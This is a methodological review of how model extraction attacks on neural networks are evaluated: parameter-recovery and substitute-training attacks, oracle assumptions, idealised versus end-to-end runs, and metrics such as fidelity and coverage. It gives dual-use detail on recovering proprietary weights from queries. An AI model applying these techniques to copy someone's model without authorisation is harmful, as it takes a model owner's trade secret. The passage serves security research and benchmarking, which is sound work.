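# Benchmarking Model Extraction Attacks: What to Report and How to Compare

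## Model extraction attacks and the case for a common benchmark

A model extraction attack is an attempt to rebuild a neural network from its answers to inputs the attacker chooses, without seeing its parameters. Companies that sell access to a model online, or ship it inside a device in obfuscated form, usually treat the parameters as a trade secret, because gathering training data, testing configurations and training the model all cost money. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for extraction. A thief wants a working copy without paying for it, while an attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy to use as a tool, for instance to search for inputs that will fool the original.

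The target model is the network under attack. The oracle is the interface that takes an input and returns the target's output, and a query is one input that the attacker sends and the oracle answers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares model extraction to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher, in which a cryptanalyst feeds in messages she chooses and works out the secret key from the results. The network's parameters correspond to the key. The paper also measures attacks as cryptanalysts do, by the number of chosen inputs and the amount of computation they require.

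### A small network and its architecture string

Most work on recovering parameters concerns fully connected ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The final layer usually omits the ReLU.

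An architecture string lists the layer widths from input to output. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2-3-2-1 network that can be worked through by hand, with two inputs x and y, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and one output. The three neurons of the first layer compute x + y + 1, x − y − 2 and 0.5x + 2y − 5. For the input (2, 2) these sums are 5, −2 and 0. Negative sums become 0, so the layer passes on 5, 0 and 0. In the second layer, the first neuron has weights (2, −4, −1) and bias −2, and the second has weights (−3, 4, 5) and bias −3. Their sums are 8 and −18, so the layer passes on 8 and 0. The output layer subtracts the second value from the first, adds 3, and returns 11.

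Longer strings are often abbreviated. For example, 784-16x8-1, which some papers write as 784-16^(8)-1, describes a network with 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output. The 784 inputs are the pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A string that begins with 3072 usually refers to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The string also determines the number of weights, but a reported parameter count may or may not include the biases. Carlini and colleagues list 784-128-1 as having 100,480 parameters, which is 784 × 128 plus 128 and leaves out the biases. Including them gives 100,609. In 784-16x8-1, the first layer holds 12,544 of the 14,352 weights, so a deep network can still have most of its parameters in the first layer.

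### Recovering parameters layer by layer

A ReLU network is a linear function around almost any input. Its slope changes only where a neuron switches between inactive and active. An input exactly on that boundary is a critical point of that neuron. In the example, (2, 2) is a critical point of the third neuron because the neuron's sum there is 0. To find critical points, the attacker queries the network with inputs along a random line and uses binary search to locate where the output's slope changes.

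In the example, an attacker can use the critical point at (2, 2) to recover the ratio of the third neuron's weights, and then its bias. On one side of the point, the neuron is inactive and the network computes 2x + 2y + 3. On the other side, the neuron is active and the network computes 1.5x + 8. The attacker can measure the slopes on both sides with a few queries. Subtracting the first set of slopes from the second cancels the other neurons' contributions, which are the same on both sides, and leaves −0.5 for x and −2 for y. Their ratio of 1 to 4 matches that of the neuron's own weights, 0.5 and 2. Since the boundary must pass through (2, 2), the attacker can then work out the bias and write the neuron in the form x + 4y − 10.

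The weights (1, 4) are the neuron's signature, meaning its weights up to a common scale and sign. *Normal Alignment* (2026) sets the scale by dividing every weight by the first, as we do here, while other papers scale the vector to length one. Either choice works because the attacker can adjust the weights leading out of the neuron to compensate. Here the recovered neuron's output is twice the true neuron's on every input, so halving the outgoing weights from −1 and 5 to −0.5 and 2.5 gives the next layer the same values as in the original network. At (2, 3), the true neuron outputs 2 and the recovered one outputs 4, and both networks return 11.

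The signature does not determine the neuron's sign. For example, −0.5x − 2y + 5, the true neuron with every number negated, has the same boundary and the same signature. But at (2, 3) its sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network returns 13 instead of 11. Adjusting the outgoing weights cannot fix this, because they would be multiplying zero. Sign recovery, the step that decides which side of the boundary is active, needs its own algorithm and additional resources. For several years researchers thought it was the hard part.

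Once the first layer is recovered, the attacker can compute its outputs for any input and attack the rest as a network one layer shorter. This stage is harder for two reasons. The attacker can no longer change one incoming number at a time, because the second layer's inputs are whatever the first layer produces. Also, a first-layer neuron that is inactive at a critical point passes on zero, so that point carries no information about the weight attached to that neuron. Carlini and colleagues therefore collected partial signatures from many critical points and merged those that agreed, up to scale, on the entries they shared. This grouping is still contested, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concentrates on it because the defence under attack changes how similar the target's weights are to one another.

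Errors in one layer also carry over to the next. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10^-6 in the first layer's weights grew to 10^-4 in the second, which could be enough to prevent recovery of the third, so they had to add a refinement step. An end-to-end attack faces this problem because it works from queries alone and builds each layer on the attacker's own recovery of the earlier ones. In an idealised run, the experimenter supplies the earlier results from the true model, so the problem does not arise.

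Everything above assumes that the oracle returns its full numerical output, which is called the raw-output setting, or soft-label in some papers. In the hard-label setting, the oracle returns only the name of the winning class, such as "dog" or "cat", so the attacker cannot measure a slope. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes from one class to another. This surface bends wherever it crosses a neuron's own boundary, and hard-label attacks start from those bends. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that adding the same linear function to every class score, or multiplying all the scores by one positive number, leaves every label unchanged. Even a copy that matches every label may therefore have quite different scores from the target's.

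### Three goals and two families of attack

No attacker can recover a model's exact parameters from queries, because rescaling the weights in compensating ways, reordering the neurons in a layer, or adding a neuron that never becomes active leaves the outputs unchanged. The strictest achievable goal is what Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy gives the target's output on every possible input. Fidelity extraction is looser and maximises the probability that copy and target choose the same label on an input drawn from a fixed distribution. Task accuracy extraction instead maximises the probability that the copy's label is correct. If the target reads a certain handwritten 7 as a 1, a high-fidelity copy repeats the mistake, while a copy built for accuracy should avoid it. The same copy can therefore score differently on fidelity and accuracy, and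 a figure for "agreement" is hard to interpret without knowing what the copy was compared with and on which inputs.

Attacks that recover parameters usually aim at functional equivalence. The other family of attacks trains a substitute model. The attacker collects inputs, queries the oracle for labels, and trains a new network on the labeled inputs. This method does not rely on ReLU geometry and scales much further. Jagielski and colleagues used it against an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images. They also argued that inherent limits prevent training alone from reaching functional equivalence.

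Substitute training attacks are also hard to compare. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that the attacker's prior access to data like the target's training data mattered more than the strategy for choosing queries, and concluded that current evaluations are misleading about how well such attacks perform. If one paper's attacker starts with better data than another's, the difference in their query counts may have little to do with the attack methods.

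Parameter recovery avoids that problem, but the number of queries it needs depends heavily on the target. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks with one hidden layer of width 3k need on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values an input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so a network of width 15 needs about a trillion queries. These networks are contrived to respond only in a tiny part of the input space, and nobody expects training to produce them. But the theorem rules out an attack that is efficient on every network of a given shape, so any claim of efficiency applies only to some class of targets, whether or not the paper specifies that class.

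### The attacks from 2020 to 2026

Carlini and colleagues started the current line of work in 2020 when they extracted a 784-128-1 network trained on MNIST with about three million queries in under an hour. However, their general method for finding signs tried every combination in a layer, and their deepest target had only three small hidden layers. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced that exhaustive search with statistical and algebraic tests. They found all the signs of a 3072-256x8-10 network in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, but the experiment covered only the signs. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) then benchmarked both steps in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* and found that the practical bottleneck was recovering signatures, which they could not do beyond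 the third hidden layer. Liu and colleagues (Eurocrypt 2026) traced this failure to underdetermined equations and to mistaking deeper neurons for neurons in the layer under attack. They carried out end-to-end attacks on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues carried out end-to-end attacks using only labels, on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

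### Four unfair comparisons

Each of these papers reports figures for queries, hours or neurons recovered. Foerster and colleagues objected that comparisons of such figures to measure progress had been unfair in four ways.

Some comparisons mix targets trained on random data with targets trained on a standard dataset. Even when the architectures are identical, training on real images pushes the weights of different neurons towards common directions, and an attack that relies on the weights being spread out evenly can fail. Ito and colleagues found that the simplest version of their sign test behaved as predicted on the second layer of an untrained network but was not useful on a trained one. They also criticise a recent hard-label demonstration because its target had neither standard training nor standard initial weights. The target had orthogonal weights, and its biases were tuned so that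 each neuron was active on about half the sampled inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

A second source of unfairness is randomness in the target's training. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data with the same settings produce different parameters. The training seed, the number that fixes those random choices, can determine whether a layer contains a neuron that never activates, which the attacker can ignore. A paper that reports one target per architecture shows the result for only one seed.

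The attack searches for critical points along random lines, so which points it finds, and how soon, depends on the extraction seed. A run may be faster because the algorithm is better or because the lines were lucky, and we cannot tell which from a single run.

Finally, comparisons have involved networks of different sizes and depths. Even at the same depth of eight hidden layers, the network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues is 256 neurons wide and those of Liu and colleagues are eight neurons wide, and there is no simple way to convert between results on the two. The wider network is not harder to extract in every respect. Liu and colleagues report that interference from deeper layers is the main obstacle in narrow networks but fades in wide ones, where the amount of computation becomes the main obstacle.

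The analogy with ciphers breaks down at this point. A cipher is a fixed public algorithm, and a good attack on it is expected to work for practically any key. An architecture string fixes far less, since the difficulty lies partly in the weights, which is to say in the key. Foerster and colleagues accordingly asked later papers to report the factors that vary behind such comparisons:

- the data on which the target was trained, and the training method
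- the training seed
- the extraction seed
- the widths of the layers and the depth of the network
- the layer under attack

Running times also need to be reported with the software and hardware used. Liu and colleagues used one desktop processor, while Canales-Martínez and colleagues used a machine with 256 cores. Query counts need to be reported with the steps they include. Ito and colleagues, for example, list the queries for collecting their initial points separately from those for recovering each layer, and collecting the initial points accounts for almost all the queries.

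The closest thing to a shared test so far is the 784-16x8-1 network on MNIST. Foerster and colleagues attacked it and stopped at the fourth hidden layer after 36 hours. Liu and colleagues used the same architecture, gave both attacks perfect knowledge of the preceding layers, and recovered most of the weights that matter in every layer. This comparison is much better than most, and the gap is too wide to explain by random seeds. But the same architecture and dataset can produce different weights, so both attacks would have to run on the same stored weights to have the same target.

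Publishing such weights would be easy, but it would not be enough, because attacks have settings that their designers tune. Liu and colleagues discard doubtful neurons using thresholds they chose for their networks, 0.1 at width 8 and 0.2 at width 16. A single common target would favor the attack tuned most closely to it, so a useful benchmark needs several trained networks per architecture, including some that designers have not seen when they choose their thresholds.

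## What the attacker is given and which steps were actually run

Two attacks on the same stored weights can pose different problems because the attackers are given different information. One attacker may see ten numbers per query while the other sees only a class name, or one may have to recover the earlier layers while the other copies them from the true model. The difference between their query counts may then reflect little more than the extra information one attacker was given. Papers usually state these conditions, but often in a list of assumptions separate from the main result.

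### What the oracle returns and accepts

Jagielski and colleagues distinguished five kinds of oracle, and Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) use this list to classify their own attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The most informative oracle returns the raw outputs. The next three return probabilities for every class, for the few most likely classes, or for the most likely class alone. The least informative returns only the name of the most likely class. With two classes, that answer carries one bit, whereas attacks that use raw outputs normally assume 64-bit numbers.

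An attacker who sees only labels needs many more queries than one who sees raw outputs. With raw outputs, the attacker measures a slope by taking a small step and reading off the change, so for a network with 784 inputs, measuring the slope along every input takes 785 queries. With only labels, the attacker has to measure the orientation of the decision boundary instead. Carlini and colleagues do this one coordinate at a time, stepping off the boundary along one input and then using binary search along another to get back onto it. Each search takes about forty queries for twelve decimal digits, compared with one query for the same number when raw outputs are available. The attacker also needs two orientations at each bend in the boundary, one from either side.

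Ito and colleagues report using about 5.3 billion queries to collect 20,000 bends on a network with four hidden layers, and about 106 billion to collect 400,000 on one with six. That is roughly 265,000 queries per bend in both cases, including the search for the bend.

The number of outputs also affects how many critical points the attacker needs. The 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed a single output, while Canales-Martínez and colleagues allowed several. Their sign test moves the input slightly to either side of a critical point and compares how far the output moves, since an active neuron should add to the movement. At some critical points, the other neurons cancel the target neuron's contribution, and the test gives the wrong answer. This is less likely to happen on most of ten outputs at once, so the attacker needs fewer critical points on a network with ten outputs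 than on one with a single output.

The precision of the oracle's outputs also matters. In the 2-3-2-1 example network, lowering x by 0.001 from the point (2, 2) changes the output from 11 to 10.998. An oracle that rounds to two decimals returns 11.00 both times, so the attacker concludes that the slope is zero. A larger step would change the rounded output, but it might cross another neuron's boundary and mix two slopes. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had a milder form of this problem even with 64-bit numbers. Their steps had to be large enough that they could accidentally switch another neuron, so they used extra queries to check that the network was still linear over the step. A query count measured at 64 bits is therefore a poor guide to how many queries an attack would need against an interface that returns four decimals.

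Parameter-recovery attacks also assume that the oracle accepts any list of real numbers. Carlini and colleagues trained their target on pixel values between 0 and 1, but for sign recovery they drew starting points uniformly between −5 and 5 in each of 3,072 coordinates. Almost none of those points is a valid image, so an interface that accepts only image files would reject them. Its 8-bit pixels would also rule out any step smaller than 1/255. Canales-Martínez and colleagues instead started their searches from CIFAR-10 images, so their attacker had some relevant data, a small advantage that parameter-recovery papers rarely count.

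### Whether the attacker knows the architecture

Both hard-label papers assume the attacker knows the number of layers and their widths. A company could easily keep these secret, but recent work suggests that secrecy would not help much. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption for convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across it. The architecture of such a network includes far more than layer widths, such as the size of the kernel, how far it moves at each step and how the network pools neighbouring results. All earlier attacks on convolutional networks took these details as known.

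The method relies on the structure of the weight vectors that a parameter-recovery attack produces in its first step. A convolutional neuron takes input from only one patch of the image, so its recovered vector is zero outside that patch, whereas a fully connected neuron's vector has nonzero entries throughout. The size of the patch gives the kernel size, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives the stride. The values in the vectors show how many different kernels the layer has, because neurons that share a kernel have the same weights in different positions.

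The attacker needs those vectors anyway, so recovering the architecture takes little extra work. Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the architecture of every model they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels, with a few additional queries and slightly more running time. They consider the problem already solved for fully connected networks. Knowledge of the architecture therefore probably distorts a comparison much less than the type of output does. The attacker must still be able to choose inputs freely and measure the effect of tiny changes. The method also depends on accurate vectors, and their accuracy in a deep layer is limited by the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the earlier layers. Papers that report results for an unknown architecture still need to state where that copy came from.

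### Data, pre-trained models and a survey of 47 papers

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), has the most thorough treatment of starting conditions for attacks that train a substitute model. It gathers 97 papers on copying the behaviour of machine learning models and examines the largest group, the 47 that attack image classifiers. Only a few of the 47 defined what their attacker knew, and some defined one attacker and tested another, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of the conditions from the experiments.

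They sorted the papers by three kinds of attacker knowledge. The first is data. If the target classifies German traffic signs, the attacker may have images from the same collection ("original" data), photographs of signs from another source ("problem-domain" data), photographs of something else ("non-problem-domain" data), or no real images. The second is the target's output, which may be labels, probabilities, or an explanation such as a map of the image regions that influenced the answer. The third is whether the substitute has the same architecture as the target. With four options for data, three for output and two for architecture, there are 24 combinations.

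The 47 papers are spread thinly over these combinations. A quarter of the combinations are empty, and more than half contain three papers or fewer. In the largest group, the attacker has unrelated images, sees only labels and uses a different architecture. This group contains at most 11 papers, but the count is uncertain because two of them do not give enough information about the architecture. No paper tests an attacker who receives explanations and has either problem-domain or unrelated images.

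Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison should stay within one combination, because an attack's method depends on what the attacker knows. For instance, giving real images to an attack designed to work without them defeats its purpose. Earlier experiments also show that these differences affect results, since attacks that receive probabilities do better than attacks that receive labels, and explanations help further. But the rule leaves many attacks with hardly anything to be compared with, and it seems stricter than it needs to be. If an attack that receives only labels matches one that receives probabilities, on the same target and with the same data and number of queries, it has achieved the same result with less information. The comparison fails only when the attack with the better result also started with the advantage.

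In other respects, the grouping is too coarse. When half of a dataset trains the target and the other half goes to the attacker, researchers disagree on whether the attacker's half is original data; the survey counts it as original. Some papers use supposedly unrelated images that include classes the target recognises, and the survey keeps these papers in the unrelated group because more than half of their images are unrelated. "Data-free" covers both attacks that use no real images at any stage and attacks that query with synthetic images from a generator trained on real ones.

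The grouping leaves out pre-training because too few papers report it. Only 7 of the 47 mention whether the target started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 mention it for the substitute. A substitute that starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, has learned a good deal about images before the first query, and the query count does not reflect this. Two papers in the same group may therefore still have unequal attackers, which is the problem that Shafran and colleagues raised about prior data. Adding a yes or no for whether the substitute was pre-trained would double the number of combinations from 24 to 48.

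The survey ends with recommendations for three stages of the work. Before running anything, researchers should specify the attacker's data, the target's outputs, what the attacker knows about the target's architecture, any pre-trained models and the query budget. The budget should include queries used to label a validation set. Researchers should use target datasets of varying difficulty, including those in the papers they want to compare with, and check whether the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training or test data. If the attacker does not know the target's architecture, the substitute model should have a different one. For the target, researchers can reuse the exact model from an earlier paper or train a new one to about the same performance.

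During the experiments, researchers should compare their attack with baseline attacks that start with the same knowledge. They should report accuracy and fidelity alongside the target's own accuracy, and keep a standard test set whole instead of taking the attacker's data from it. They should relate the number of queries to the complexity of the target or its task, and remove each new component of the attack in turn to measure how much it contributes.

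Beyond their advice on experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend trying the attack on real commercial services and against current defences, publishing negative results and documented code, and disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly. Testing on commercial services is hard to reconcile with the other recommendations. They acknowledge that a live service's training data is hidden, that the service may change between runs and often limits queries, and that copying it may harm its owner. They still recommend such tests, as long as the set-up does not change during them.

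Most of this advice also applies to parameter recovery, except that researchers need to reuse the exact target model. Training a new target to the same performance is a reasonable substitute for sharing the model only when the goal is to copy behaviour. Researchers recovering weights also need to report how much of the true model the experimenter gave the attack, which the survey had no reason to include.

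### End-to-end attacks and idealised runs

Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported a time of 32 minutes for recovering the signs of their eight-layer CIFAR-10 network. This assumes that the attacker already has every neuron's signature and, for each layer, full knowledge of the layers before it. The figure is also a projection. They measured a mean of 234 seconds per neuron and calculated that 256 cores, processing all 256 neurons of a layer in parallel, would need about four minutes per layer. But a layer is finished only when its slowest neuron is, and the slowest in the seventh layer took 684 seconds, so that layer would take over eleven minutes with one core per neuron.

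A reader who took the 32 minutes as the time needed to extract the network would have made a bigger mistake, because that figure excluded the step that later stopped Foerster and colleagues. The sign-recovery result was correct and useful, but it did not show whether anyone could extract an eight-layer network.

Carlini and colleagues gave their hard-label attack more help. Their abstract describes extracting nearly one million parameters from a trained CIFAR-10 network, 3072-256x3-64-10. In the experiments, they assumed that all earlier layers had been perfectly extracted, and they computed the orientation of the decision boundary from the true weights, without a binary search. They also detected when a neuron switched by looking at the network's internal state, as Ito and colleagues point out. With this help, signature recovery took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with additional GPU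 support, and they estimate that sign recovery takes about eight and a half hours. The 16 hours exclude the time needed to sort the collected bends by neuron, which they expected to take weeks if done naively for a million bends.

Carlini and colleagues disclose all of this, call the implementation a proof of concept and leave a full black-box version to future work. A later version of their paper includes an end-to-end run on an artificial network. We can make a rough guess at how many queries the help saved. If finding a bend takes 265,000 queries with 784 inputs, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs, then a million bends on a network with 3,072 inputs would need about a trillion queries. Carlini and colleagues describe the shortcut as saving a constant factor, which is true in theory, but saving a trillion queries could determine whether an attack is practical.

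The same attack can be run end-to-end in one experiment and given part of the true model in another. Carlini and colleagues describe the work of Foerster and colleagues as an end-to-end attack on networks with no more than 100 neurons in two hidden layers. When Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues tested that attack on the much deeper 784-16x8-1 network, they supplied the preceding layers from the true model. A paper should therefore say for each figure whether the run was end-to-end, rather than apply the label to the method as a whole.

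Idealised runs are still the cleanest way to compare two algorithms for the same step, because both can start from identical inputs. Ito and colleagues compared their sign-recovery method with that of Carlini and colleagues on a 784-128x5-10 network trained on MNIST. They gave both methods the same 50 bends per neuron, exact signatures and exact earlier layers. Their method found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, and the older one found 337. The older method had an advantage, since it could follow the boundary without measurement error. But its designers recommend about 1,000 bends per neuron in these layers, so the test shows which method is better when bends are scarce but doesn't measure how well the older one can do.

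Idealised runs also let researchers test an attack on a network's seventh layer without first recovering the previous six, and they show which step caused an attack to fail. A failure in these runs is more informative than a success. If an attack cannot recover the fifth layer when given the first four exactly, it is very unlikely to do so from its own approximations. A success does not show whether the attack would still work if the earlier layers were slightly wrong.

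For the CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and colleagues usually recovered weights to 18 bits or better, an error of at most about 4 × 10^-6. But they started each layer with exact copies of the earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much errors would grow from layer to layer in a full extraction. In the 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, errors grew a hundredfold between the first layer and the second. At that rate, an initial error of 4 × 10^-6 would reach 4 × 10^-4 in the second layer and 4 × 10^-2 in the third, with one hidden layer still to recover. That rate comes from a different attack on a different network and may not apply here.

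An end-to-end run can show whether errors build up from layer to layer. In the runs by Ito and colleagues, they did not, even over six hidden layers: the largest error in any hidden neuron's signature was 9.34 × 10^-6. These runs did need an extra procedure for finding the neurons' signs. In the idealised test, which used exact numbers, the researchers could often determine a neuron's sign by algebra from a single bend, and this let them correct every mistake. The small errors in an end-to-end run made the algebra less reliable, so they assigned the most certain signs first and then flipped any that disagreed with the boundary orientations they had collected.

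However, their end-to-end networks were 16 neurons wide, while the network in their idealised test was 128 wide. Full runs usually take more computation, so idealised runs can reach larger networks. One way to narrow the gap would be to add a deliberate error to the supplied earlier layers, starting at about the size the attack leaves when it recovers them itself, and increase it until the step fails. This would take little more computation than an idealised run and would show how accurate the earlier layers have to be.

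## Measuring how much of the model was recovered

A query count means little without a measure of how accurate the resulting copy is. On a 784-128-1 network, the 2019 attack of Jagielski and colleagues needs about 1.2 million queries and the 2020 attack of Carlini and colleagues about 3 million, but the older attack produces a far less accurate copy. In the comparison that Carlini and colleagues published, the largest error in any weight was about 0.29 for the older attack and 1.4 × 10^-9 for the newer one. The copy's output could be off by as much as 34 with the older attack, and by at most 4 × 10^-8 with the newer one.

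Judged by label agreement, the older attack is nearly perfect. When Jagielski and colleagues ran it on MNIST networks of about this size, the copies chose the same label as the target on 99.98% of the test digits. About one in 10,000 of the attack's slope measurements was wrong, and each error corrupts one weight and, through it, the neuron's bias. The two results are compatible because a wrong bias shifts the output on many inputs but rarely changes which digit gets the highest score.

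### Agreement on labels

Let T(x) be the label that the target gives an input x, C(x) the copy's label and y the correct one. Then:

- accuracy = Pr[C(x) = y]
- fidelity = Pr[C(x) = T(x)]

Both probabilities depend on the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and varied only the random choices made in training. The networks agreed on 93.4% of the ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the target, and 60.2% of images made of uniformly random pixels. Even the 93.4% is less impressive than it looks, because the networks were about 90% accurate, and two networks that are each right on 90% of the images must agree on at least 80% of them.

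For the hard-label setting, Ito and colleagues call a copy C ε-functionally equivalent to its target T if Pr[C(x) = T(x)] ≥ 1 − ε under a stated distribution, which is a fidelity requirement. They tested their copies on 100,000 inputs, drawing each of the 784 values from a standard Gaussian distribution. The copies of the MNIST networks with four and six hidden layers agreed with their targets on 98.477% and 99.948% of these inputs. For the corresponding Fashion-MNIST networks, agreement was 100.000% and 99.744%.

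About half the values in such an input are negative, while MNIST pixels never are, so these figures measure agreement on noise. Agreement on digits could be higher or lower. It would also help to know how often the target gives its most common label on noise. If it gave one label 95% of the time, an extracted model that always returned that label would score 95%.

Ito and colleagues also report that they recovered every neuron except dead ones, which never activate, and almost-dead ones, which they define as active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. Excluding these is reasonable because an attacker seldom finds their boundaries. But a neuron that rarely activates on Gaussian inputs may activate on a real input, such as an image of a handwritten 4. The agreement test could not detect this because it draws its inputs from the same Gaussian distribution, where an almost-dead neuron can affect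 only about 1% of them.

The exclusions mattered little in these experiments. They removed three of the 96 hidden neurons in the six-layer MNIST network, one of 96 in the six-layer Fashion-MNIST network, and none in the four-layer networks. Yet the lowest agreement, 98.477%, came from a four-layer network. Ito and colleagues suggest numerical errors and unrecovered almost-dead neurons as possible sources of disagreement, but only numerical errors could apply to that network. Its copy gave a different label from the original on 1,523 inputs, even though every hidden neuron's signature was accurate to within 10^-5. The signature error doesn't cover the biases or the output layer, so the errors may be there.

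### Parameter error and functional equivalence

When the goal is to recover parameters, the evaluator can compare the recovered values with the true ones, but first has to match the neurons, because the copy may list them in a different order and at different scales. Carlini and colleagues pair each recovered neuron with a true one and rescale it to match, adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate. The largest parameter error is then max |θ − θ̂|, taken over all pairs of a true parameter θ and its matched counterpart θ̂.

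A small value is good evidence of a faithful copy, but a large one does not prove that the copy is bad. Carlini and colleagues found copies whose outputs were within 3 × 10^-14 of the target's on practically all inputs, even though the matching procedure had failed. They suspect that networks can compute the same function in ways that reordering and rescaling do not account for.

They therefore also compare outputs. Let f be the target, g the copy and S a region of inputs. The two networks are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on S if

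Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

Here ε is the error the evaluator tolerates, and δ is the share of inputs allowed to exceed it. To find ε for δ = 10^-9, Carlini and colleagues ran both networks on a billion random inputs and took the largest difference between their outputs.

Sampling cannot establish the case δ = 0, because that case covers every input in S. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so nobody has an efficient method that works for all networks. Carlini and colleagues compute upper bounds instead, using two methods. One propagates the errors in the weights through the layers, and the other uses an optimisation solver, which is practical only for small networks.

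Anyone who reuses the first method should rederive the bound. The printed formula multiplies the error entering a layer by the error in that layer's weights, then adds the error in the biases. For a first layer with wrong weights and correct biases, this gives a bound of zero, because the input has no error. The published values may still have been computed correctly, since every ε for δ = 0 is larger than the corresponding ε for δ = 10^-9, as it should be. For a 40-20-10-10-1 network, the values are 9 × 10^-8 and 3 × 10^-10. Some of that 300-fold gap may come from a loose bound rather than from rare bad inputs.

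Liu and colleagues use a relative version of the definition, in which the condition inside the probability becomes |(g(x) − f(x)) / f(x)| ≤ ε. An absolute error of 0.01 is trivial when outputs run into the thousands but serious when they are around 0.02, and dividing by f(x) corrects for this difference in scale. However, the relative measure becomes unstable when the target's output is close to zero. If the target returns 0.001 and the copy returns 0.002, the absolute error is only 0.001, but the relative error is 100%. Readers therefore need to know which version each paper used before they can compare values of ε.

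### Effective weights and coverage

Papers also report the percentage of weights recovered, which depends on which weights are counted in the denominator. Some weights never affect the output in the region of interest, for example because they lead out of a neuron that is always inactive there. Liu and colleagues call a weight effective on S if at least one input in S makes both of the neurons it connects active. In their three test networks, roughly a hundred weights fail this condition, about as many as one or two of the small hidden layers contain.

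Counting only effective weights still treats them all as equally important. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced coverage, which counts inputs instead:

coverage = Pr[ no unrecovered weight is effective at x ], for x drawn from S.

A weight is effective at x if both neurons it connects are active at x. The evaluator estimates coverage by sending random points from S through the true network and counting those at which no missing weight is effective.

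A small network shows how far apart the two percentages can be. Take a 100-2-2-1 network whose inputs all lie between −1 and 1, and let s be the sum of the hundred inputs and x₁ the first of them. The neurons compute the following sums, each followed by a ReLU:

- first layer: p = s + x₁ + 10 and q = s
- second layer: m = p + q − 5 and n = −p + 0.5q + 8

The output is m + n. Neuron m switches on where p reaches 5, which happens when s is between −6 and −4. Neuron q is inactive at all those points, so m's critical points carry no information about the weight from q to m. The critical points of n also carry no information about the weight from q to n, but this is harmless because q and n are never active together and that weight is not effective.

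Suppose an attack recovers everything except these two weights and sets both to zero. It has found 204 of the 205 effective weights, or 99.5%. When s is negative, q is inactive and the copy is exact. When s is positive, the target returns 2s + x₁ + 5 and the copy returns s + x₁ + 5. If every input is 0.1, the target returns 25.1 and the copy returns 15.1. Since s is positive on half of the region, coverage is 50%.

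The same copy scores quite differently on the other measures. Its largest parameter error is 1. Its absolute output error reaches 100 when every input is 1, but its relative error always stays below 50%. If the oracle reported only whether the output exceeded 4, fidelity would be 100%, because both networks' outputs exceed 4 whenever s is positive.

Liu and colleagues call the weight from q to m unreachable, meaning that it is an effective weight whose earlier neuron is inactive at every critical point of the later one. A query-intensive weight does have informative critical points, but they are hard to find. More queries help only with query-intensive weights. In idealised runs on a 784-8x8-1 MNIST network, doubling the number of critical points reduced the query-intensive weights from 11 to 5 but left all 8 unreachable ones, and coverage rose only from 74.12% to 74.78%. In a 784-16x8-1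 network, which had no unreachable weights, the same doubling cut the missing weights from 25 to 7 and raised coverage from 71.35% to 79.53%.

However, a weight is unreachable only for a particular kind of attack. Ito and colleagues recover such weights from the boundaries of neurons in the next layer, which those weights affect.

The end-to-end attack on the 784-8x8-1 network shows this mismatch in practice. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.68% of the network's effective weights, but coverage was only 74.82%. They missed about 21 of some 6,600 weights, and the target uses at least one of those on a quarter of the region. One unreachable weight in the seventh layer connects two neurons that are active together on 11% of the region.

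The 99.68% also makes the attack look more successful than it was, because most of the weights are in the first layer. Recovering only that layer would give a score of nearly 95%. In layers five to eight, which are the hardest to recover, the attack recovered between 85% and 93% of the effective weights. Percentages for each layer are much more informative than a total for the whole model.

The reported recovery can also depend on whether weights or complete neurons are counted. In their comparison on the 784-16x8-1 network, Liu and colleagues credit the attack of Foerster and colleagues with at least 37.5% of the fourth layer's weights, because it had completed 6 of the 16 neurons when it stopped and may have found parts of the other ten. An attack that finds 15 of the 16 weights of every neuron would recover 94% of the weights but no complete neurons.

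### The effect of wrong signs

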